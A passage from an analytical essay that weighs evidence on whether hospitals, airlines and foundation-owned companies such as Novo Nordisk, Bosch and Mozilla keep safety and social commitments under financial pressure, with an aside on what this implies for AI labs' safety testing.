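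### Deaths in nonprofit and for-profit hospitals

A more recent study, *Can Nonprofits Save Lives Under Financial Stress* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), does make that comparison, with a different kind of shock. It uses records of 34.2 million stays at 542 California hospitals between 2004 and 2014. Some hospitals had more than a fifth of their long-term debt falling due in 2008, when loans were very hard to renew. The researchers matched them with hospitals of similar size and overall debt that had less to repay that year, and compared death rates among patients with the same diagnosis, age group and gender.

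Across all the hospitals under pressure, the death rate rose by about 0.1 percentage points more than in the matched group, against an average of roughly 2.5 per cent. Almost all of this extra rise occurred at the for-profit hospitals. The gap between them and the nonprofits was about 0.4 points, or one-sixth of the average death rate, which is a very large effect for a credit crunch. The gap was even larger among patients who came in through the emergency department, who had little choice of hospital.

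For-profit hospitals under pressure cut spending on medical staff and equipment by more than nonprofits did. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to cash, since nonprofit hospitals, which have no owners to pay, had larger reserves when the crisis began. Deaths also rose less at hospitals with more cash, and there was no sign that donors or the government had given the nonprofits extra support. In 2013 a rating agency changed its method, which let cash-rich hospitals borrow more. Deaths then fell at for-profit hospitals and stayed the same at nonprofits, consistent with only the for-profits having been short of money.

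On this account, the nonprofits did better because they had more cash, not necessarily because their managers cared more about patients. A for-profit hospital whose owners had left as much cash in the business might have done just as well. Other research, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge, found that investment by nonprofit hospitals depends on cash flow about as much as investment by for-profit companies does, and that nonprofit hospitals shifted towards more profitable treatments in 2008.

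The two hospital studies can be reconciled, because nonprofits may have protected the patients they admitted while dropping services for people they no longer admitted. The California data record whether a patient died during a hospital stay. They omit people who never reached a psychiatric emergency unit because it had closed, and a trauma patient taken by ambulance to a more distant hospital counts in that hospital's figures. Dropping services would be a reasonable way to ration money, but the effects would mostly not show up in the usual measures of quality.

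### What makes a commitment easy to cut

Maintenance, training and supervision cost money now and pay off over years in fewer accidents and less downtime, so a company that needs cash this quarter may cut them even when they are a good investment. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate, very roughly, that each injury costs a company $99,000 in higher wages, lost production and other expenses, yet companies short of money still had more injuries.

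A cut is also easier to make if nobody can see it. Companies don't generally track their total spending on safety, partly because so much of it is staff time or slower work. The aluminium company Alcoa, for example, set a speed limit of four miles an hour for forklift trucks on one factory floor. If a manager lets drivers go faster, the only change in the accounts is higher output.

The effects of a cut are also hard to see. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 100 chance of a fatal explosion each year, and skimping on maintenance doubles it to 2 in 100. The careful plant has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding an explosion for ten years, and the careless one has an 82 per cent chance. Even a decade without an explosion is therefore little evidence of which plant it is, and the manager who made the cut will probably have moved on by then. The US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed the 2005 explosion at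 BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers, on a decision not to replace a worn valve, made under pressure to reduce costs.

Finally, a commitment is easier to cut when the harm falls on people who can't do much to the organisation. Workers can at least demand higher pay for a dangerous job. People who need addiction treatment have little influence over a hospital's budget, and in California the extra deaths were concentrated among patients with public insurance and those already at high risk. When the harm falls on strangers, the company never bears the $99,000 or its equivalent.

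These features don't matter equally. Hospitals kept treating patients who couldn't pay, even though that care also benefits outsiders. Distressed airlines let lost baggage increase, which passengers easily notice. The most important factor seems to be whether someone who can see the cut can punish it soon enough to matter to a manager who needs the money now. By that measure, much of an AI lab's safety testing would be vulnerable to cuts, because its benefits are distant and uncertain and go mostly to people who aren't the lab's customers.

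### Where rules stopped the cuts

Dranove and colleagues suggest two reasons why free care at American hospitals did not fall. Federal and state rules require hospitals to treat emergencies whether or not the patient has insurance, and some states publish how much unpaid care each hospital provides. Psychiatric emergency units had no equivalent protection, and hospitals cut them.

Rose suggests that the largest airlines' accident record may not have depended on profits because the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air safety regulator, supervised them more closely and left them less room to skimp. Other possible reasons are that large airlines had easier access to credit and that passengers knew more about them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but all of them imply that small firms need closer supervision when money is tight.

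A 2003 study by Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt had fewer violations of workplace safety rules, the opposite of what the injury data would suggest. Debt may force managers to be more disciplined. But Cohn and Wardlaw point out that the study had a small sample, did not compare each workplace with itself over time, and measured violations rather than injuries. Inspection records may also miss some cuts, since a company short of money may keep up whatever inspectors check and spend less on training and supervision, which they don't check.

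Lawsuits are a weaker safeguard in a crisis because a company cannot pay out more than it has. When a company close to bankruptcy skimps, its owners keep the savings if it survives, while its victims and creditors bear most of the losses if it fails. Lawsuits also take years to reach a judgment, so a company that may run out of cash within months has little reason to worry about them.

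## Foundation-owned firms in the 2008 financial crisis

The California hospital study did not establish whether nonprofits treated patients better in 2008 out of conviction or because they had more cash. The same question arises for foundation-owned companies. Most of the evidence on them comes from one research group, Thomsen and colleagues at Copenhagen Business School, who have few companies to study. Thomsen estimates, very roughly, that 2,500 enterprise foundations worldwide own 4,300 independent companies, or 0.002 per cent of all companies, and advises readers to treat the research cautiously.

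### Low debt and long lives

How a company gets through a crisis depends partly on what its owner did with earlier profits. In Danish data for 2003 to 2012, Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies had less debt than others, changed owners and managers less often, and survived longer. These companies also scored higher on an index of long-termism that combined finance, investment and employment. Schröder and Thomsen later estimated that foundation-owned companies live about three times as long as others on average, as they would if, for example, 2 per cent of them disappeared each year compared with 6 per cent of other companies.

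Fewer exits are not all evidence of resilience, because exits include takeovers, and a foundation that refuses to sell prevents those whether its company is doing well or badly. Long managerial tenure is also ambiguous, since the owner may be patient or inattentive. The finding on debt is more useful, because Cohn and Wardlaw found that injury rates at American companies in ordinary years were related to a company's debt but not its cash.

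Among large listed companies the advantage is smaller. In the working-paper version of *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability*, Schröder and Thomsen report debt of 22 per cent of assets at foundation-owned companies and about 27 per cent at both family-owned and investor-owned ones. Foundation-owned companies also held slightly less cash, 11 per cent of assets compared with 12 or 13 per cent, although the paper describes their cash buffers as greater. Their financial buffer is mainly unused borrowing capacity, which only helps if banks will lend. Buchanan and Kaya (2024) found in *How Foundation Ownership Affects Creditor Governance* that banks give foundation-owned firms better loan terms.

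Holding more cash might reduce the profitability advantage of foundation-owned companies. The coefficients in Schröder and Thomsen's financial study imply that when cash is 10 per cent of assets, a foundation-owned company's return on assets is about 3 percentage points higher than that of another company with the same share of cash. The advantage disappears when cash reaches 23 per cent of assets. The estimate is only weakly significant, but it fits the worry that managers misuse large reserves.

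### Company value after the crash

For the financial study, Schröder and Thomsen searched databases, annual reports and company websites and found 237 listed companies with a foundation as controlling shareholder. They excluded banks, insurers and utilities, because regulation affects their results, and foundations with government-linked activities. They kept only companies whose foundation was the largest owner and held at least 20 per cent of the votes. After these exclusions and gaps in the data, 97 companies remained. They matched these by industry and total assets with family-owned and investor-owned companies, for a total of 296 companies with figures for 2001 to 2020. Schröder (2026) still lists the study as a working paper, so its numbers may change.

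Over the whole period, the foundation-owned companies earned 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points more on their assets, before interest, tax and depreciation, than the others. Most older studies found no significant difference in performance, according to Block, Jarchow and colleagues in *Performance of foundation-owned firms in Germany*.

Schröder and Thomsen tested whether investors marked down foundation-owned companies less than others during the crisis. They first matched the companies again, more strictly. They estimated each company's probability of being foundation-owned from its size and industry, and paired two companies only if their probabilities differed by less than half a percentage point. They then ran the difference-in-differences regression set out earlier, in which β₂ measures how much more the Tobin's q of foundation-owned companies rose between the earlier years and 2009–2010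 than that of the others.

| Comparison | Observations | Extra rise in Tobin's q | Plausible range (95 per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched companies | 479 | 0.37 | 0.05 to 0.69 |
| Matched companies, allowing for general changes from year to year | 479 | 0.38 | 0.07 to 0.69 |
| All companies, each compared with itself and with others in its country that year | 880 | 0.17 | 0.00 to 0.34 |

For a company with $1 billion in book assets, an extra 0.38 means a market value $380 million higher than it would otherwise have been. This is a large effect, since the average company in the sample was worth about $1.4 billion per billion of assets. The estimate of 0.17 would still matter to shareholders, but it is less than half as large and barely statistically distinguishable from zero.

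The smaller number, 0.17, is probably the better one, because the two groups are spread differently across countries. The United States and Japan supply 48 per cent of the observations on comparison companies but only 4 per cent of those on foundation-owned companies, which are concentrated in Denmark, India, Austria, Sweden and Germany. Share prices recovered much faster in India in 2009 than in Japan. The first two regressions allow for fixed differences between countries, such as Indian companies usually trading at different multiples from Japanese ones, but only the third allows for differences in how fast share prices recovered. The third also uses the full set of companies instead of the matched ones, so some of the drop from 0.38 to 0.17 may have come from that change.

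Timing also complicates the valuation result. Schröder and Thomsen count 2009 and 2010 as the years after the crisis, and their parallel regression for staff numbers starts in 2007. If the valuation test covers the same years, as its number of observations suggests, then 2008 belongs to the "before" period, although share prices had already collapsed by the end of that year. The coefficient would then combine how little value foundation-owned companies lost in the crash with how quickly they regained it. A company whose shares fell sharply in 2008 and recovered in 2009 would look resilient on this measure.

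A few very successful companies may also account for much of the average lead. Over the whole period, foundation-owned companies had an average Tobin's q of 1.63 and the others 1.32, but the medians were 1.07 and 0.95, so the typical foundation-owned company had a much smaller lead. The lead was also far larger in the life sciences than elsewhere, and Novo Nordisk is the obvious example of a very successful company in that sector. The crisis test compares drug companies with each other, which helps, but one exceptional firm could still move the average in a sample of this size.

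Even a precise estimate would not settle what matters for safety commitments, because Tobin's q measures what investors will pay for a company, not their reasons. In 2009 they might have paid more for a company because its owner had kept the engineers and the research programme, because it had no loans falling due, or because it sold something people still needed, such as insulin. Schröder and Thomsen suggest that investors may expect a foundation to support its company when money is short. However, few foundations could do much, since most of their wealth tends to be in that company.

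### Jobs, pay and the stock market

Schröder and Thomsen also report that foundation-owned companies reduced their headcount by less than the others between 2007 and 2010. They describe the estimates as "not highly significant", possibly because of the small sample, which has 197 observations over four years, or about 50 companies a year across both groups.

The size of the estimate is a bigger problem than its statistical significance. The regression uses the logarithm of the number of employees, and the coefficient is 0.67. Because e^0.67 is about 1.96, this implies that foundation-owned companies ended up with almost twice as many employees as they would have had if their staff numbers had moved like those of the other companies. Gentler layoffs could not produce a gap that large in two years of recession. The data are consistent with anything from 8 per cent fewer employees to more than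 four times as many.

The most likely explanation is that the regression compares averages across companies, adjusted for size, industry and country, instead of following each company over time. The result can therefore change a lot when a few large employers are missing figures for some years. Its direction is consistent with both the theory of long-term commitment and the Danish index of long-termism, but it is nearly worthless as a measurement of how many jobs foundations protected in 2008.

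The evidence on pay is contradictory. Earlier Danish research by Børsting and Thomsen found higher wages and better job retention at foundation-owned companies. In the international sample, Schröder and Thomsen found lower labour costs per employee, and they suggest that people accept less money to work for an owner with a purpose. The lower costs could instead reflect the large share of observations from India, where wages are low. India supplies 16 per cent of the observations on foundation-owned companies and under 2 per cent of the others, and this regression controls for a country's legal tradition and growth rate but not for the country itself.

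Schröder and Thomsen compared listed and unlisted foundation-owned firms, matched by size and industry, using a set of 369 firms. The listed firms earned 3.4 percentage points less on their assets, or 4.9 points less after further adjustment for size and age. They also invested less in buildings and equipment each year, by about 3 per cent of assets. Schröder and Thomsen think that outside shareholders press listed firms for short-term earnings, which weakens the foundation's commitment.

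That may be right, but foundations have a reason to list companies that need money and little reason to list those that produce plenty of cash. The unlisted firms could therefore be more profitable because profitable firms stay private. The figures also combine good and bad years, so they don't show whether listed firms cut more deeply in 2009. Studying that would be valuable because the type of owner would stay constant and only the pressure from other shareholders would vary.

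### Environmental and social scores

The other study, *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (Journal of Corporate Finance, 2025), uses ESG scores, which are a rating agency's marks from 0 to 100 for a firm's environmental, social and governance conduct. The published abstract reports that foundation-owned firms scored higher, especially on the environmental and social parts, "maintained ESG activities during the financial crisis", and committed to larger emission cuts after the 2015 Paris climate agreement.

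The working paper, which gives the crisis figures in detail, covers 178 listed companies in 28 countries, 57 of them foundation-owned. A foundation needed only 10 per cent of the votes to count as the owner here, provided it was the largest one. Each foundation-owned company is matched with a family-owned and an investor-owned company of similar size in the same industry. Heineken is a sensible family-owned match for Carlsberg, but good matches were scarce. Schröder and Thomsen had to match the shipping group Maersk with the smaller Hapag-Lloyd and with Nippon Suisan Kaisha, a Japanese seafood company.

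These are the average scores before and after the crisis:

| | Before the crisis | 2009–2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-owned companies | 45.2 | 59.1 | +13.9 |
| Other companies | 44.3 | 53.8 | +9.5 |
| Gap | 0.9 | 5.3 | +4.4 |

The difference in differences is 13.9 − 9.5 = 4.4 points. Schröder and Thomsen estimate it at 5.4 or 5.8 points in regressions that adjust for size, debt, profitability and other features and compare each company with itself. Given the margins of error, the true figure could be anywhere from nearly zero to about 11 points.

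Both groups improved. The other companies' scores rose by 9.5 points across the recession, and these averages show no sign that those companies cut back. Copenhagen Business School's summary of the research, however, says that foundation-owned firms maintained their performance in 2008 "while other firms reduced sustainability efforts". The working paper supports only the milder claim that foundation-owned companies improved faster. Some companies may well have cut programmes in 2009 and resumed them later, but an average over six years would not show it.

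The pre-crisis data are also thin. The "before" row contains 22 observations of foundation-owned companies and 52 of others, and the "after" row contains exactly six times as many of each, which fits 22 and 52 companies with one year of scores before the crisis and six after it. If just two of the 22 had raised their scores by 50 points for an unrelated reason, such as a new sustainability department, the group's average would have risen by 4.5 points, which equals the entire raw effect. Schröder and Thomsen checked for earlier differences and found none, but two groups with similar scores in a single year may still have been on different trends.

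A company's score can also rise because its reporting improves. The agency compiles its marks from what companies publish, and it grades each company relative to others. From the 2009 financial year, Denmark required its largest companies to report on their social responsibility. Danish companies supply about a quarter of the foundation-owned observations in the financial study and probably a similar share here. A Danish company that had done the same good works for decades could have gained points in 2009 by describing them, and the regression does not adjust for changes specific to one country. In ordinary years, the scores may instead understate what foundation-owned companies do, since Schröder and Thomsen believe these companies are somewhat reluctant to publicise it.

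### Which companies to compare them with

The result depends on the comparison group. Across all years, with the usual adjustments, foundation-owned companies scored 10 points higher than family-owned ones overall and 13 points higher on the social part. In the working paper, their gap with investor-owned companies was −0.8 points, effectively zero. Investor-owned companies scored higher on governance, but the difference was only marginally significant. Using scores from another agency, S&P Global, Schröder and Thomsen again found an advantage over family-owned companies and none over investor-owned ones.

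Thomsen's later summary, in IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, reports an advantage of 7.7 to 8.3 points over "conventional" companies. That figure compares foundation-owned companies with family-owned and investor-owned ones combined, as does the crisis regression. Neither result therefore shows whether foundation-owned companies did better than companies with dispersed shareholders. After 2008, they may have done better only than family-owned ones.

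Schröder and Thomsen offer two reasons for the lack of a gap in scores. Investors can choose companies that already have good scores, whereas a foundation is stuck with the company its founder left it. Investor-owned companies are also under more pressure to publish the information that earns a high score. Both explanations are plausible, but if they are right, stock market pressure was producing some of the behavior that foundation ownership is supposed to produce, at least while sustainability was fashionable with investors.

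The working paper also compares foundation-owned and family-owned companies on each part of the social score. Foundation-owned firms had the largest advantage in product responsibility, at 17 points, and human rights, at 15. Their 9-point advantage on workforce was only weakly significant, and their 7-point advantage on community involvement could easily be due to chance. Product responsibility is the closest to a safety commitment, since the agency intends it to capture whether a firm makes sound and safe products, but it too depends on what firms report.

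### Injuries

Injury rates are harder to improve by writing a better report. The working paper includes the lost-time injury rate, which is the number of injuries that keep people off work relative to the hours worked. The rate was 1.6 lower for employees of foundation-owned companies, and 0.8 lower when contractors were included. Both differences are statistically significant, but the paper gives no average rate, so it is difficult to judge whether 1.6 is modest or very large.

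The gap remains after the regression adjusts for debt, cash and profitability, which weakens the case for low debt, the explanation suggested by the American evidence. Ownership itself may have an effect, perhaps because managers stay longer or staff have more training. The gap may also reflect differences in which companies report injuries. The injury figures cover only 801 observations, fewer than half as many as the same table has for whether a company has a sustainability committee, and companies with a bad injury record have a reason not to report it.

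Foundation-owned companies were about 7 per cent less likely to have such a committee, but they recycled more of their waste and emitted less carbon per unit of revenue, and their employees were somewhat more satisfied. Schröder and Thomsen see this as a reason to doubt that committees achieve much.

These results are averages over 2003 to 2020, so they don't show what happened during the crisis. Cohn and Wardlaw tested whether injuries rose when an individual American company ran short of money, but nobody has yet done the same for foundation-owned companies. That would be the most direct available test of whether a foundation protects safety under pressure.

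### Who is in the sample and who paid for it

The sustainability study faces a different selection problem from the financial one, because founders who already cared about pollution or their workers may have chosen foundation ownership. Schröder and Thomsen reply that most of the foundations are decades old and that their founders had reasons unrelated to sustainability, which became a concern only later. This is a good answer for carbon emissions but a weaker one for the treatment of workers, which many founders did care about.

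The financial study is also missing some companies. Schröder and Thomsen began with those that a foundation owned in 2020 and then checked their annual reports for earlier changes of ownership. A company that went bankrupt in 2009, or whose foundation sold it that year to raise cash, would not be on the list, so the study misses the cases in which a foundation had to choose between keeping its votes and saving its company. The number of foundation-owned companies with data rises from 57 in 2007 to 92 in 2019. This is consistent with a list drawn up in 2020, but better data coverage could also explain it.

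This also affects a test that Schröder and Thomsen present as evidence against selection. They found that companies with more than 45 years of foundation ownership performed better than those with less. If founders had simply picked good companies, they argue, the advantage should fade with time. But a company can only reach 45 years of foundation ownership by surviving that long, and the weak ones dropped out along the way. Failed companies are also missing from the comparison group, probably in larger numbers, which would bias the results the other way.

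The two studies are also not independent confirmations. They cover the same crisis and share a research team. In *Enterprise Foundations and Sustainability*, a commentary on both papers, Lan presumes that they also draw on the same set of companies.

Foundations paid for much of this research. The Carlsberg, Lundbeck and William Demant foundations, which all control companies of the kind studied, are among the funders of both papers. The Novo Nordisk Foundation pays for Thomsen's chair. In 2026 the Bitten & Mads Clausen's Foundation, which controls the Danish engineering company Danfoss, gave the business school a further 1 million kroner for research on foundation ownership. It described the grant as an investment in "developing the very model upon which the Foundation is built".

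Schröder and Thomsen disclose their funding, and their papers include results that weaken the case for foundation ownership, such as the lack of a gap between foundation-owned and investor-owned companies. They also predicted, in their financial hypotheses, that foundation-owned firms would do worse. Summaries written for the public tend to leave out the papers' qualifications, so the tables are a safer guide. A replication by a team with other funders and its own list of companies would be useful.

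### Commitment or prudence

Even if foundation-owned companies did behave better after 2008, the foundations' ideals may not be the reason. In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2025), the legal scholars Eldar and Ørberg distinguish income-generating from socially oriented control and argue that most foundations own companies for the income. A foundation that depends on one company for its income over the next century has a strong reason to avoid scandals, strikes and lawsuits, so what looks like social responsibility may simply be prudence.

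In an invented example, a company can spend 2 a year on a product recall system, which saves it an expected 3 a year. It can also spend 2 a year on cleaning its waste water, which saves it 0.5 and people living downstream 5. A foundation that wants dividends for a hundred years pays for only the recall system, while a foundation with a social purpose pays for both. The two foundations' companies may have the same ESG score if their reports never mention the river.

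Schröder and Thomsen see foundation ownership as a commitment not to maximise profits at the expense of others, because the charter is legally binding and board members' pay generally doesn't depend on profits. They acknowledge that foundations need profits, but say that for many, profits are a means to a social end. In the financial study, they found that foundation-owned companies were more likely than others to publish a purpose beyond profit. This is weak support for their view, since any company can easily publish one.

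However, they concede much of the objection in their own theory. They expect higher scores partly because of the prudence argument, that a foundation with all its wealth in one company will want insurance against risk, and that good relations with workers, customers and regulators provide it. The disagreement is narrow and friendly. In March 2026, Philea (2026) published an article by Sanders, Thomsen and Ørberg in favour of the European model law for enterprise foundations.

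The data suggest prudence more than purpose, without ruling out purpose. Foundation-owned companies were at least as profitable as the others, which the business school presents as good news because responsibility apparently had no financial cost. But if the owners gave nothing up, the result doesn't show that a foundation would make a sacrifice. Foundation-owned companies also paid out about 9 percentage points more of their profits as dividends, which is what an owner that needs the income would want.

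The best evidence that foundation-owned companies act out of purpose comes from their carbon emissions, because most of the harm from emissions falls on people outside the company. Foundation-owned companies emitted less carbon per unit of revenue than other companies, and they committed to larger cuts after the Paris agreement. Companies owned by charitable foundations also had environmental scores about 20 points higher than those owned by foundations that benefit a family, but Schröder and Thomsen urge caution because the family-foundation group has only 72 observations. Saving energy also saves money, so prudence could explain some of these results too.

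In an ordinary recession, a prudent owner and a committed one may behave the same way, because both expect to own the company for decades and want to protect its reputation. They behave differently when the company might not last the year. An owner who may be bankrupt in 2010 gains little from avoiding a lawsuit in 2015, but a promise to strangers matters as much to those strangers as before. Large listed companies with low debt seldom came that close to failure in 2008.

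One result in the working paper suggests what happens as a company moves in that direction. Schröder and Thomsen followed each company over time and related its ESG score to its equity, the share of its assets financed without borrowing. They found no relation among family-owned companies. Among foundation-owned companies, a fall in equity from 60 to 40 per cent of assets went with a score about 4.4 points lower, as much as the raw advantage they gained after the crisis. The drop came in the social and governance parts of the score, while the environmental part held steady. Schröder and Thomsen read the link as a sign of long-term thinking, since owners who chase short-term profits borrow more. It also means that the foundation-owned companies did less for others when their own finances were weaker.

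## What foundations did when their companies lost ground: Novo Nordisk, Bosch and Mozilla

Foundation-owned companies' social scores fell on average when their finances weakened, but averages don't show who decided to do less or what else they could have cut. Novo Nordisk, Bosch and Mozilla have all recently lost ground under controllers with a purpose other than profit, and we can trace the individual decisions made in each case.

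The three companies divide money and votes very differently. Novo Nordisk's foundation holds its shares through a holding company, Novo Holdings. The percentages for Novo Nordisk come from *Hvordan sikrer erhvervsdrivende fonde vækst, innovation og kapital* (Sørensen, 2026), a talk by the foundation's chair, and those for Bosch come from its *Corporate profile 2024* (2024).

| Company | Who owns the capital (per cent) | Who holds the votes (per cent) |
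|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | Foundation 28, other shareholders 72 | Foundation 77, other shareholders 23 |
| Bosch | Charitable foundation 94, a second non-profit 5, Bosch itself 1 | Trust 93, founder's descendants 7 |
| Mozilla Corporation | Mozilla Foundation 100 | Mozilla Foundation 100 |

Novo Nordisk's foundation would be very hard to outvote. Its special shares carry ten votes each. If it holds all of them, its percentages of capital and votes imply that every 100 shares in the company carry about 314 votes, of which the foundation has 242. The company could then issue about 170 new one-vote shares for every 100 existing shares before the foundation lost its majority. The foundation therefore did not act in 2025 out of fear of losing voting control.

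### Novo Nordisk

Novo Nordisk pioneered a new class of weight-loss drugs with Wegovy and briefly became Europe's most valuable company. Then its American rival Eli Lilly overtook it, and a shortage of Wegovy let sellers of copycat versions into the market. By October 2025 Novo Nordisk's shares had lost 56 per cent in a year, according to Hipwell and Parker's *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change* (2025).

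Novo Nordisk's accounts looked much healthier than its share price. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* puts the company's sales at 309 billion kroner (about €41 billion), up 6 per cent, and its operating profit at 128 billion, down 0.5 per cent. But the company's share of the world diabetes market had fallen from 33.7 to 30.1 per cent, and it expected sales and profit to shrink by 4 to 12 per cent in 2026. So when the foundation stepped in, the company feared falling behind but was not in a commercial crisis. AI labs have mostly faced the same kind of pressure.

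The foundation began by seeking a change of chief executive. In May 2025 Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen would leave. It said the foundation's board had opened the discussion because of "recent market challenges" and the falling share price. Sales and profits had almost tripled during Jørgensen's eight years in charge. He told Fortune (2025) that he got the news in a video call that was supposed to be an ordinary catch-up. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had run the company from 2000 to 2016, joined the company's board as an observer. The company's chair, Helge Lund, said its strategy had not changed.

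Mike Doustdar became chief executive of Novo Nordisk in August and began cutting jobs in September. The company planned to remove about 9,000 of its 78,400 positions, 5,000 of them in Denmark (Novo Nordisk, 2025), where Eurofound (2025) expected the losses to fall mainly on staff functions such as IT. By the end of the year the company employed 69,505 people, so it had made nearly all the cuts in less than four months.

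Novo Nordisk expected to save 8 billion kroner a year from the job cuts, about 6 per cent of its operating profit, and to spend it on research and sales in diabetes and obesity. It could easily have afforded to keep the jobs, but it thought these other uses of the money were more important.

The third step was to change the board. The directors proposed adding a few people with new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted wider changes before the annual meeting in March. "It was a matter of speed and scope, basically, that we disagreed on," Sørensen told analysts, adding that the board had been slow to recognise how the US market was changing. According to Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), the directors took account of the foundation's majority of votes and called an extraordinary meeting. In November the chair, the vice chair and five independent directors left, and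 Sørensen became chair. Only the head of Novo Holdings and the four directors elected by employees stayed.

To do this, the foundation set aside one of its own rules. It acknowledges that the group's governance principles do not allow one person to chair both the foundation and the company, and says Sørensen will hold both posts for no more than two or three years. Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen describe the dual role as unprecedented in the company's history. The rule had protected the company's board from this kind of direct control, and the foundation waived it within six months of its first intervention. This is a warning about safeguards that a controller writes for itself and can waive by itself, though waiving one is not the same as breaking a promise to patients.

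### Income, competitiveness or patients?

The foundation's stated concern was competitiveness. It wrote that it wanted to be closer to the board's discussions so that the company would be well placed "to secure future growth and realise its potential". In October the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) gave Sørensen two tasks, to help the company regain its growth and to find a permanent chair, and justified the hurry by citing the interests of the company and its shareholders. The company's announcement of the job cuts mentions patients as the millions who remain untreated, who are also the customers it hopes to win.

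Eldar and Ørberg go further in *The Limits of ESG in Assessing Nonprofit Control*, arguing that the foundation stepped in because the company might stop producing the cash that pays for the foundation's grants. They see this as confirmation that its control is income-generating rather than socially oriented. That reading fits the foundation's charter, which sets out philanthropic aims such as medical research and diabetes hospitals, and its stated mission as an owner, which is to be engaged and earn attractive returns. But they wrote before the autumn, and the full-year figures complicate their argument.

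| Billion kroner | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dividends to Novo Holdings from Novo Nordisk and its sister company Novonesis | 13.0 | 15.4 |
| Novo Holdings' gain from selling Novo Nordisk shares | 10.1 | 0 |
| Novo Holdings' net profit | 53.1 | 17.0 |
| The foundation's own profit | 10.8 | 8.0 |
| Grants the foundation awarded, net | 8.1 | 10.8 |

The gain from share sales disappeared because Novo Nordisk suspended its share buyback, but the dividends grew. The foundation awarded 2.8 billion kroner more than it earned and took the difference out of its equity. Including philanthropic investments, it gave 11.8 billion kroner, a record according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *DKK 11.8 billion (€1.6 billion) awarded to benefit people and the planet*. It expected to award slightly more in 2026. In June 2026, it set aside 450 million kroner over six years to help obesity, diabetes and heart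 disease researchers turn their work into products, according to B.T.'s *Novo-fond vil hjælpe fedmeforskere med at få midler på markedet* (2026).

So the foundation was not short of income when it intervened. It could keep giving because it depends less on one company than most foundations of its kind do. Over the past ten years, about half of Novo Holdings' results have come from investments other than Novo Nordisk. Novo Holdings (2026) reports that those investments grew slightly in 2025, to 226 billion kroner, while its total assets fell from 1,060 billion to 694 billion, mainly because Novo Nordisk's share price dropped. The foundation also keeps reserves, partly so that it can support a company that needs capital by buying new shares, without giving up votes.

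So if the foundation wanted income, it was income many years ahead, and over that long a period it is hard to tell an owner who wants dividends from one who wants a strong company. Concern for patients is also hard to distinguish, because a drug maker that loses sales to Eli Lilly treats fewer patients. The motives can be told apart only where patients gain at the company's expense, as in President Trump's campaign to cut the price of Ozempic, Novo Nordisk's diabetes drug, to $150 a month. Hipwell and Parker list that campaign among the company's troubles.

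The episode is mixed evidence for the theory that firms nobody can buy are slow to react. Sørensen himself called the board's failure to rein in overexpansion "a huge failure". But the foundation acted within about a year of the shares starting to fall, and more drastically than the directors wanted. It is harder to say whether the foundation was right. In November 2026 the company raised its forecast for the year to between a 2 per cent fall and a 2 per cent rise, according to Morningstar's *Novo Nordisk Lifts Outlook as Rollout of Wegovy Weight-Loss Pill Continues* (2026). The pill helped, but drugs take years to develop, so the new board deserves little of the credit.

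### Bosch

Bosch, the world's largest supplier of car parts, has no listed shares, so it faces no pressure from a falling share price. A charitable foundation, the Robert Bosch Stiftung, owns 94 per cent of the company and receives dividends, but has no say in how the company does business. The foundation passed its votes to a trust, the Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, which owns only 0.01 per cent of the capital. The Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* describes this as a way to keep charity and business separate. Bosch describes the trust's task as safeguarding the company's long-term existence, and "in particular its financial independence".

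Bosch has announced several rounds of job cuts since 2024. In September 2026 it said it would cut half of the 1,800 jobs at its Nuremberg plant, which mainly makes parts for combustion engines, by the end of 2029, according to Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Bosch halbiert seine Belegschaft in Nürnberg* (2026). In November it announced 750 further cuts at Abstatt, also by the end of 2029, and blamed weak demand in Europe and new Asian competitors, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Bosch streicht in Abstatt weitere 750 Arbeitsplätze* (2026). Its engineering subsidiary plans to cut another 100 jobs.

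Bosch workers have kept more protection for their terms of employment than for their jobs. In October 2026 Bosch said it would move about 62,500 employees into new subsidiaries. MOZ's *Bosch ordnet Konzern neu* reported that their working conditions were meant to stay the same, but that doesn't settle how many jobs will remain. The three-year timetable at both sites gives people far more time to retire or find other work than Novo Nordisk's four months. It doesn't guarantee that the plants will survive, and the union IG Metall warned that Nuremberg could close altogether after 2029, according to Evertiq's *Bosch to cut 900 jobs at Nuremberg plant* (2026).

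None of this conflicts with the trust's task of keeping the company alive and independent, and it may even result from that task. A company that refuses to sell shares to outsiders has fewer alternatives to cutting costs when profits weaken. A trust that guards independence can therefore make redundancies more likely, even though it also protects the company from investors who want quick returns.

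Of these cases, Bosch's cuts are the hardest to explain by a wish for dividends. The charity that would benefit from higher profits has no vote, and the trust that holds the votes has almost no claim on the profits. In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, the temptation to skimp should be weak, but Bosch still made cuts. The most likely motive is the company's survival, although the reasons on record are management's, and the trust has not had to explain itself at a shareholders' meeting as Novo Nordisk's foundation did.

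### Mozilla

Mozilla sees its mission as keeping the internet open to everyone. The non-profit Mozilla Foundation is the sole owner of the Mozilla Corporation, which develops the Firefox web browser. In 2020 Mitchell Baker was both the corporation's chief executive and the chair of the foundation's board.

Most of Mozilla's income came from advertising through search engines, and its American revenue depended on a deal with Google, one of its main rivals, according to Layoffs.fyi. It had already cut about 70 jobs in January 2020, before the pandemic took hold in the United States. When advertising weakened, it first paused hiring, reduced its wellness allowance and cancelled a company-wide meeting (Baker, 2020, *Message to Employees Change in Difficult Times*). In August it laid off about 250 people and closed its Taipei office. Those who left kept their base pay and health benefits until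 at least the end of the year, according to Gizmodo (2020).

Baker wanted to spend more on products that could earn money. NDTV lists the article-saving service Pocket, a virtual private network, and security and privacy products among the company's priorities. Mozilla therefore kept security as a line of business, but we can infer little from that about its less visible work of finding weaknesses in Firefox, which is free and brings in no extra money when it becomes safer. Baker said the change was necessary for Mozilla's mission because a company without money could not build a better internet. That is probably true, but the same argument could justify cutting almost anything except the products that sell.

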